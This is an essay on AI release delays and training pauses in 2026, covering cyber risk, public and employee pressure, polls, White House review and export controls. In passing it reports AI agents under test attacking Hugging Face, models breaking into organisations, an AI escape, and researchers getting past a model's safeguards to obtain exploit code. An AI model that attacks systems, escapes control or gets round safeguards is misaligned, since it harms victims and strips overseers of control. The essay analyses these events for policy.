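Many attackers may not want a more capable model yet. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that opportunistic criminals look for easy money and still get it from flaws that are years old. They use AI for phishing messages, copied websites and some parts of an attack. A delay would barely affect this kind of crime. It should matter more to patient groups with a particular target that have run out of old flaws to try but can't afford a team to find new ones. The best-funded intelligence services already have such teams, although a strong model would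 let them attack more targets at once.

### Medicine and science

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He has a personal reason for urgency, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a disease kills a million people a year, a cure that arrives six weeks late comes too late for about 115,000 people, and opponents of delay are right to count them.

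But a six-week release delay would rarely postpone a cure by six weeks. Researchers can keep using the previous model, and a drug still has to go through years of trials. In Lifland's model, a six-week pretraining delay set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by two to three days. If useful capabilities, and cures with them, were set back by the same amount, the figure in the example would fall to between about 5,500 and 8,200 people, which is still a large number.

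A developer can also release most of a model and hold back the dangerous functions, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Physicists lose almost nothing under this approach, but biologists may lose a good deal because Fable's classifiers also send many biology questions to a weaker model. A poorly targeted safeguard that stays in place for a year could easily set medicine back more than a six-week delay would.

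Amodei thinks time has become more valuable. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour that researchers needed to study. He now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. A slowdown that long would do far more harm by delaying cures than one of a few weeks, and it has to be justified by dangers much larger than unpatched browsers.

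### Models that only their developers can use

While a company withholds a model from the public, its own staff can usually keep using it. They may use a tool nobody else has to write better software, do faster research and build the next model. Amodei wrote in January that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves", in an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He pointed to their control of data centres, their expertise and their influence over tens or hundreds of millions of users.

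But a general release would only partly correct this, because the public would get the guarded version while the company kept the unguarded one and anything it had trained since. Limiting internal use and giving outsiders access to the company address the problem more directly, and Anthropic has tried both. Without these measures the objection is strong, particularly when a long delay coincides with rapid research inside the company. A developer that withholds a model because it is dangerous has a weak case for letting its own employees use it without restriction.

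### The lead over China

A long American pause could use up the country's entire lead of about seven months, but a release delay leaves a company's best internal model as far ahead as before. The company may lose customers to a Chinese model in the meantime. Interconnects adds that if future models improve by learning from user data, the developers that release fastest could gain better models as well as sales.

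Withholding a model may even protect the technical lead, because rivals without access to it can't *distil* it by training their own models on its outputs. Distillation takes much less computing power than starting from scratch, and Anthropic says that doing it on a large scale can bring the best Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones. American companies that cite China as a reason to release quickly should explain why the release won't also help Chinese developers catch up.

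The objection is much stronger against a training pause. Lifland, who wants a pause anyway, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He sees this as a reason to negotiate with China, and to resume training slowly if the negotiations fail.

### Whether the feared attacks followed release

In April, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained Mythos Preview, and Mowshowitz wrote that a flood of zero-days would bring "chaos". Lambert (2026) collected these statements in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* to test a claim he had made a few weeks earlier. He had argued that GLM-5.3 was as capable as Mythos, that little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, and that an open-weight Mythos in April would have been more or less fine.

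Some called what followed "Black October". The worst flaw, PHP2Shell, let attackers run their own code on servers that use PHP, the programming language behind much of the web. Dowling (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped* that the security company Wiz found the flaw with AI-assisted fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Fixes came out on 21 October. The British government took 32 of its services offline, mostly as a precaution while staff installed the fixes. In the same week GitLab, a platform for storing and building software, fixed a 12-year-old flaw of the highest severity.

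*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit the flaw to 17 October, days before the fixes appeared. Someone had either found the flaw independently or learned of it early. The article also reports mass activity soon after the fixes appeared, when many servers were still running outdated versions of PHP. Given the experiments with published fixes, this later wave was to be expected.

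Lambert largely stands by his earlier view but is nervous about it, and is no longer sure "fine" is the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software. Between The Hacks' *Black October and Cybersecurity's Urgency Problem* accepts that PHP2Shell was serious but objects to treating every severe flaw as an emergency for every organisation. A rising count of severe flaws is also ambiguous, because it goes up when defenders find them.

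Other incidents don't settle the matter either. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists three attacks in which AI did most of the work:

- a spying campaign that Anthropic reported in autumn 2025, before Mythos existed;
- the attack on Hugging Face, which came from models under test inside OpenAI;
- suspected Chinese attacks on several government bodies in an Asian country by mid-August, about two weeks before GLM-5.3's weights were due.

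None of the three cases followed the open release of a model as capable as Mythos. But they show that AI can carry out real attacks, and the second shows that this can happen without any release.

The largest theft of the autumn is also weak evidence that AI is causing new harm. In late October hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, The Record reported in November. The attackers hijacked one of Binance's AI tools, but the security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that this was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. Lambert also warns that the cryptocurrency industry has such a long history of thefts that one more is little evidence of new harm to society.

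By mid-September, three months after Fable 5 went on general sale and nearly three weeks after GLM-5.3's weights were due, Sanabria had seen no increase in the use of zero-days. The prediction of immediate chaos looks wrong so far, at least for models no stronger than GLM-5.3. The reason is less clear. Fable's safeguards may have worked, and criminals may have been content with old flaws. The five months between Mythos Preview's announcement and GLM-5.3 may also have given defenders time to fix the most dangerous flaws. If so, the delay helped, but zero-day use might also have stayed level without it.

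Investigators usually can't tell which model an attacker used, and someone who runs an open-weight model on a private machine leaves no record with the model's developer. Careful intruders can also stay hidden for months. The best general statistics are too old to help. Verizon (2026) found that 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting software flaws, overtaking stolen passwords for the first time in the report's 19 years. But the data come from 2025, before any of the models at issue existed.

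## Public and staff pressure on developers

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. The letter's backers wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk. No leading developer agreed to the pause and no government ordered one. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, that July.

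The companies had little to fear from ignoring the letter. Most signatories didn't work for them, the public was taking up ChatGPT very quickly, and nobody could point to a company that a model had broken into by itself. Two months later, more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed a one-sentence statement from another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). It ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Top executives of three leading AI companies signed this one, probably because it didn't ask them to do anything in particular.

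Later letters made narrower or more radical demands. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), current and former employees of frontier companies asked to be able to speak publicly about risks without retaliation. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety counted over 50,000 signatures, five of them from Nobel laureates, but the leading developers continued their work.

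### What employees asked for in July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, says its signatories' employers believe they could be close to automating AI research. It warns that capabilities might then grow faster than people can understand or control, and that society may need "the option to buy time". But it says no company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody yet has a way to slow everyone down together. The signatories therefore ask the US government to back international work on the technology and rules "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

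The signatories are asking for the means to slow down, and they leave open whether anyone should use them. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that they don't want a pause. Some coverage made the request sound much stronger. ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) described employees as urging the government to slow AI development.

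The statement doesn't mention cyber-attacks either. Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, linked it to them in a personal comment, citing CyberGym and ExploitGym as evidence that AI agents can now find and exploit real flaws. OpenAI's agents were being tested on ExploitGym when they attacked Hugging Face.

*Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories on its first day. Nearly a quarter of them (267) were anonymous, a high share for such a mild text, which suggests that some employees thought signing even this could harm their careers. The total passed 1,200 the next day, and Willison later put it at 1,324. The named signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

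The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports some of the differences among the signatories. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. Leo Gao of OpenAI, however, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". They would probably not all have signed a text that asked for much more.

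The statement is hard to count as pressure on OpenAI or Anthropic, because both companies endorsed it, as thezvi noted the day after it came out. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. The signatories did not threaten to resign or refuse work. In effect, employees and employers were lobbying the federal government together, and they did not get what they wanted. Two months later, President Trump reached an accord with six companies under which, according to Basu's summary, they were to press ahead.

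The endorsement may still have mattered later, because a company that has publicly agreed that a slowdown might become necessary will find it awkward to call the idea absurd when its own staff propose it.

### Resignations and warnings in September

Jacob Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Around 8 September (reports differ on the day), he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. In his view, OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood this well but believed they had to reach superintelligence first because nobody else would be as careful (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

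Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days. Others had resigned with similar warnings, to much less effect. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares the post's reach with 6.1 million views for Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, and about one million for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development, according to Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*.

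Lichtenberg offers two explanations. One is that Americans had already turned against the industry over data centres. The other is an *availability cascade*, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. Cascades can spread true and false warnings equally easily, so the number of views is not evidence that Coxon was right or that Sharma was wrong.

Two other differences probably helped. By September the public knew that AI agents had broken into real companies, which had not yet happened when Sharma left. Coxon also had support from people who still worked at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10%, and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they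 are". Hubinger's estimate is high but not far from the answers in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers that Nolan cites, where the typical answer was 5% for extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI.

These warnings could have cost Anthropic money, since it was about to sell shares to the public at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion. The investor Azeem Azhar, quoted by SiliconANGLE, wrote that an honest company would have to list the risk in its securities filing. OpenAI's public warning came from someone more senior, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

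The companies responded within days. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on Saturday 12 September, after Amodei published his plan for pacing, the four biggest developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Anthropic committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. According to Huamani and Chan (2026) in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Altman also wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

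The timing is close enough to suggest a connection. But in June Anthropic had already asked for a way to pause AI development, and in July Altman had talked about pacing, so Coxon probably influenced when the companies spoke more than what they believed.

### Campaign groups and protests

Campaigners did not think the summer's pauses were enough. When OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, replied that humans would need "more than a unilateral temporary pause" to stay in charge (Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*). He wanted governments to stop the creation of superhuman autonomous systems immediately. Groups like his can lobby and can embarrass a company that breaks a promise, but OpenAI loses nothing directly by disappointing them.

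Opponents of data centres have more power, because a developer can't train larger models without somewhere to put the chips. They held 142 protests in 42 states on 18 July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. In the first quarter of the year, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth roughly $130 billion, according to a count by the group Data Center Watch, cited by Lichtenberg. New York's governor ordered a one-year moratorium on large new data centres. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict it.

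But these campaigners were mostly asking for something other than slower model releases. Humans First, the conservative group that coordinated the July protests, wants each community to decide what is built there and does not support a state or national ban. People near the sites worry about electricity bills, noise, air pollution and water. If the campaigners keep winning, they could considerably slow the training of future models, but they can't delay the release of a model that a company has already trained.

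### What pollsters asked

Most Americans would like AI to develop more slowly, but the size of the majority depends on the question asked. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which was campaigning for a ban at the time, asked about an immediate pause. Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reports a question that had respondents choose between caution and staying ahead of China. Pollsters asked more simply about the speed of AI development in the surveys covered by Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered respondents four courses that AI companies might take.

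| Poll | Who answered | Question, in substance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | US adults | Do you support an immediate pause until safety is proven? | Just under two-thirds in favour |
| Balara, for Fox News, December 2025 | Registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | 8 in 10 carefully, 2 in 10 rapidly |
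| Fox News, early 2026 | Registered voters | How fast is the use of AI moving in the US? | 6 in 10 too quickly, 6% too slowly |
| Tech Newsday, on an Economist/YouGov poll, May 2026 | Americans | How fast is AI developing? | 71% too fast |
| Labow, for AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | How fast is AI technology developing in the US? | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 September 2026 | US adults | Should developers have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows AI down? | 86% yes, 9% no |
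| Quinnipiac University Poll, same survey | US adults | What should US AI companies do? | 30% stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

More people want to slow AI development than want to stop it, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same result from its own September poll. Democrats favor a slowdown more than Republicans do, but in the AP-NORC poll 54% of Republicans also thought AI was developing too fast.

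These majorities existed before the summer's accidents. In the polls on speed, between 60% and 71% of people said "too fast", and the highest figure came in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Pollsters use different samples, so small differences between their results mean little. Quinnipiac asked the same question in March and September, and the result changed little. In September, 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Worry about serious risks may have grown more, since YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a rapid rise.

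None of the questions in the table mentions hacking, and many people who want AI to slow down are thinking about work. In a March poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), seven in ten adults said AI would cut jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that by September 27% of workers feared technology would make their own job obsolete, up seven points in a year. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed a Minnesota truck driver who expected self-driving trucks to replace him. A six-week release delay to fix software flaws would not address that concern.

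Opposition to data centres is a different kind of pressure. In the March Quinnipiac survey of 1,397 adults, 65% opposed a data centre in their community, and 72% cited electricity costs and 64% water use, according to Texas Scorecard (2026).

The September Quinnipiac survey comes closest to asking about cyber-attacks. In it, 52% of respondents were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents. The first answer could include criminals using AI to hack, but also terrorists using it to make a biological weapon. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), an earlier survey for the advocacy group, found that 63% thought AI could be used dangerously in the next few years. The question's examples were weapons of mass destruction and blackmail, which probably encouraged people to say yes.

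The polls are therefore good evidence that voters would accept slower AI, but poor evidence that they want a developer to hold back a model because it can hack. They also suggest that the public would rather not leave the decision to the companies. About three-quarters of adults told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In June, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that voters preferred mandatory standards to every alternative it offered. The institute campaigns for such standards and wrote the alternatives, but Quinnipiac, which does not campaign for them, got a similar result, with 86% in favour of independent standards.

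### The November elections

AI was a prominent issue in the midterm campaign, mainly because of data centres. Voters had no obvious way to slow AI down by choosing one party over the other. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Disapproval of Trump's handling of AI was 67%, but he was not on the ballot.

Voters had a clearer choice in local ballot measures. On 3 November they sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 measures across ten states, according to CNBC's count in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. The measures would restrict construction, and opponents again cited bills, water and pollution.

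These results put no condition on the release of any model, and both OpenAI and Anthropic released new flagship models that month. An executive could still reasonably take the results as a sign that the public has lost patience with AI.

### Investors, customers and rivalry with China

Two days after the developers endorsed a slower pace, Cheng (2026) pointed out in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that other forces were still pushing them to accelerate. Money is the most obvious one. Some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to talk less about catastrophe, according to a report in The Information cited by Axios, although another told Axios that the warnings were credible. Many people who have never bought AI company shares also have a stake, because a record one-third of American wealth is in stocks that depend on expectations about AI.

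Not all investors want speed regardless of risk, since a disaster would cost them money too. Anthropic went public in November, and its shares rose when it disclosed a delay. OpenAI has said it will not go public this year while it continues its safety work. Safety may not be the only reason, since Nolan had reported a week earlier that the offering was already slipping towards 2027.

Customers rarely ask a developer to release models faster. They switch to a better model, often within weeks, as Vercel's usage data showed. Some have also organised, and more than 50 companies signed the July letter defending open-weight models. Several of them use Chinese ones, according to the Center for AI Safety. The signatories wanted wider access and more competition between suppliers. If an American developer restricts its best model, these companies can use other models instead.

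Fear of China affects developers mainly through the government. Trump opposes slowing AI development because he thinks China would gain an advantage, and companies that depend on Washington for export rules and contracts have good reason to care about his view. The public cares less about competing with China. Slightly under half of adults in the AP-NORC poll said it should be a highly important goal of AI policy, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control.

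### The charges of hype and regulatory capture

According to Fortune (2026), sceptics think AI companies talk about danger to make their products look all-powerful. Coxon denied that his post was a "marketing stunt". He had less to gain from one than most because, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. The Associated Press reported that on 14 September, two days after the chief executives called for a slower pace, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax".

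The argument about extinction is likely to continue, because nobody can test that prediction in advance. But there is independent evidence of the hacking. Hugging Face detected and contained the July attack by itself, and reported it to the police days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI can't have staged the attack to sell a model, and the story did at least as much to embarrass the company as to advertise it.

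A more serious charge is *regulatory capture*, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves, usually at the expense of smaller competitors. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X in October 2025 that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Competitors have made related complaints. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected in September to letting a few powerful companies from one country agree on limits under a waiver from competition law. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued in the Wall Street Journal that it would be dangerous to treat an extreme concentration of power as the only safe path.

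Both men run companies that would like to catch up, so they have an interest too. But Gomez is right that a rule can be unfair even when the danger it addresses is real. Any common limit on the speed of progress would tend to protect whichever company was ahead when it took effect, and in November that was Anthropic. It is harder to accuse a company of regulatory capture if it holds back its own model at its own expense than if it asks the government to hold back every developer.

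### Whether pressure caused the delays

Nolan wrote in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused training "partly in response" to the July statement. That can't be true of OpenAI's first pause, which began before the statement. It is possible for Anthropic, which disclosed its own incidents two days after the statement. But Anthropic had just found that its models had broken into three organisations, which is enough to explain why it paused some training.

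Pressure and delays also had a common cause. The employees' statement followed the attack on Hugging Face, and Marks cited such attacks when he backed Coxon. Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, told Axios in August that laboratory researchers were worried because the problem was "more long-term and widespread" than they had first thought. If an accident alarms staff, the public and executives at once, a pause after a protest is weak evidence that the protest contributed to it.

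General public opinion is an even weaker explanation. In the spring, clear majorities already thought AI was moving too fast, yet OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing models with no publicly known pause in training. Opinion hardly changed between May and September, so it can't by itself explain why the companies began to pause in July.

The Astra warning of 7 August is a less clear case. By late July, several outside experts had told Fortune that the Hugging Face episode might have crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold, at which the company had promised to halt development. OpenAI based its warning on test results for Astra, a different model from the unreleased one involved in the attack. But outsiders had been publicly asking whether OpenAI would keep its promise, which must have made it harder for the company to interpret doubtful results generously. This kind of pressure works only if a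 company has published a rule that outsiders can cite.

Outside pressure is more likely to have influenced OpenAI's second pause than its first. The escape of 20 September did far less damage than the attack on Hugging Face, yet OpenAI stopped training for about twice as long and also stopped running its most capable models. A second failure in two months would justify a stronger response. But OpenAI announced the pause less than two weeks after Altman had publicly endorsed a slower pace, when a mild response would have looked hypocritical. The incident probably caused the pause, and the pressure may have made it longer.

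Pressure is more likely to have caused Anthropic's delay in pretraining than any of the other delays, because the company says no incident prompted it. The delay began in November, two months after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's promises. But Amodei had wanted a slower pace since at least September, so he may have been acting on his own views. Records of when Anthropic's leaders first discussed the delay, and what worried them then, would help settle the question.

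## Government review before release and proposals for binding rules

A Quinnipiac poll in September found that most Americans think AI developers should have to meet independent safety standards. Developers don't need federal permission to release a model, but the Trump administration has set up a voluntary review. In June 2026 it also used export rules to force Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its general release.

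### How the review came about

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump revoked his predecessor's order that AI companies test their models for safety and share the results. In December 2025 he signed an order against state AI laws, according to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*.

Claude Mythos Preview changed attitudes in Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what the model could do to the financial sector. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, who doesn't normally deal with AI policy, was receptive to his concerns, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. By early May, officials were considering an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that some of them wanted to see each model before release but have no power to block it. Others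 publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that must approve new drugs before they can be sold, according to Tech Policy Press.

The supporters of a light review won. Trump cancelled a signing ceremony planned for 21 May, saying he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" over China, PBS reported. He had reportedly taken calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The order he signed on 2 June gives the government up to 30 days with a model, down from 90, according to R&D World. The May draft had already ruled out compulsory licensing, so the companies' clearest gain from the delay was a shorter review.

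### What the June order allows

The order, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs officials to develop a classified test of cyber capabilities and to set the level at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects military networks, decides whether a model has reached it. Developers can then choose to do any of the following:

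- ask the government whether a model they are developing is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days in the order come before a model's release to trusted partners, which can be much earlier than its public release, though news reports usually describe this as a review before public release. If the order had been in force in the spring, officials could have examined Mythos Preview before Microsoft and Apple received it in April, two months before the public got a version.

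The order sets no standard that a model must meet before release and no consequence for doing badly. The classified threshold determines which models the government may examine. Officials can share their findings with the developer and help decide who gets early access. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or "preclearance".

The order also addresses the shortage of people to fix software. It sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of fixes. It also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

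### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

On Friday 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government stopped a release by other means. At 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a directive to deny access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including its own foreign employees. It described the directive that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. They were unavailable by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation.

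The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got past Fable's safeguards. Their method led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws. All eight other models Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

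If those tests are right, the withdrawal took very little away from attackers. But Anthropic ran them in its own defence, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release had led to the controls. The dispute may therefore have been as much about Anthropic's reaction as about the flaw.

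The Miami Herald reported that an anonymous source close to Anthropic said the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. This is one side's account. If it is true, a developer can cooperate with a review, get approval and still have to withdraw the model within days.

The controls ended in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", in a letter reported by Fortune (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day, after 19 days. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models, staff to help with testing, and computing power.

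Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments. He wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The word "approve" seems inconsistent with an order issued four weeks earlier, which disclaimed any system of approval.

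### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice, effective immediately, that one company needs a licence to export something. It also relied on the concept of a *deemed export*, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States legally counts as an export to that person's home country.

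Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the deemed-export rules fit a chatbot poorly. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, but a Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. The regulation cited in the letter also concerns military-intelligence users from particular countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter covered every foreign national.

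The department could reply that access to a model amounts to release because foreign developers can copy its abilities by distilling it. But the rules exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The control category for model weights that the Biden administration planned might have given the government a firmer basis, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded that rule in May 2025.

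Lawfare called the legal framework "at least facially plausible", but published its analysis before the letter was public. The Harvard essay drew on the letter itself, so it is the better guide. One company, Legion Legaltech, sued the government on 23 June. Members of Congress also questioned the action, which the Office of Congressman Liccardo (2026) said appeared to be a significant new use of export powers. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

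The R Street Institute objects that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. This is true of open weights, which anyone can copy. But Fable 5 ran on servers that Anthropic controlled or could cut off, and it became unavailable worldwide in under seven hours. The control was effective but crude, since Americans lost access too.

### Voluntary review in practice

Two weeks after the Fable directive, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Sam Altman agreed but told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). At first only a small group of customers got access, and 高 reports that officials had to approve each one. The wider launch followed on 9 July. Forlini noted that Google also gave the government early access to a cyber model that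 month.

The framework that officials showed companies on 4 August was meant to make these arrangements routine. According to Axios, it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs and limited employee access.

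In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) interprets "employees" as the developer's own staff. If this is correct, the review would improve safety by also restricting use inside the company, where the attack on Hugging Face began.

It is less clear who does the testing. The NSA's director decides which models are covered. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The August framework gives the review to officials from several offices. 高 reports that nobody was in overall charge of dealing with the companies, and that Bessent, Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, were leading the work jointly.

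Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology described this as in effect a system of "soft compliance". In her view, a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides that its model is a national security risk. The events of June support her view. The framework gives officials no power to stop a release after a bad result, but they can ask the company to limit it, as they did with GPT-5.6, and what happened to Fable 5 gives the company a reason to comply.

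### Proposals for binding rules

Anthropic complained about the Fable directive while asking Congress to let the government block unsafe models. These positions are compatible because the company wanted that power to be set out in law and used under a fair procedure, based on technical evidence.

Amodei had described in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, what such a law might contain. Until then he had supported only transparency rules, because nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, and a law written too early might impose useless paperwork while missing the real risks. Because of Mythos Preview, he decided it was time to go further. He bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration. Developers would have to submit any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power to outside testers, who would assess four risks: cyber-attack, biological weapons,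 loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release.

The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. A threshold based on computing power is easy to apply before anyone has tested the model, but it would miss a small model that was unusually good at hacking. Simon Mattias Koser of the AI start-up Tzafon told R&D World in June that small models could not yet do such work on their own. A law would need a way to adjust the threshold when that changes.

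In November Amodei proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (in which AI systems build better AI systems without human help), and pacing of the frontier. The first two carry over from his June proposal. The speed limits and pacing go much further because they would restrict what a company does before it has anything to release. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is a small voluntary version of such a limit.

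The AI Kill Switch Act deals with models that are already running. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend (Rozen, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, 2026).

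The attack on Hugging Face appears to fit that definition, but a shutdown order would not have helped much, because OpenAI stopped its agents the day it noticed them. A developer also could not obey such an order for an open-weight model.

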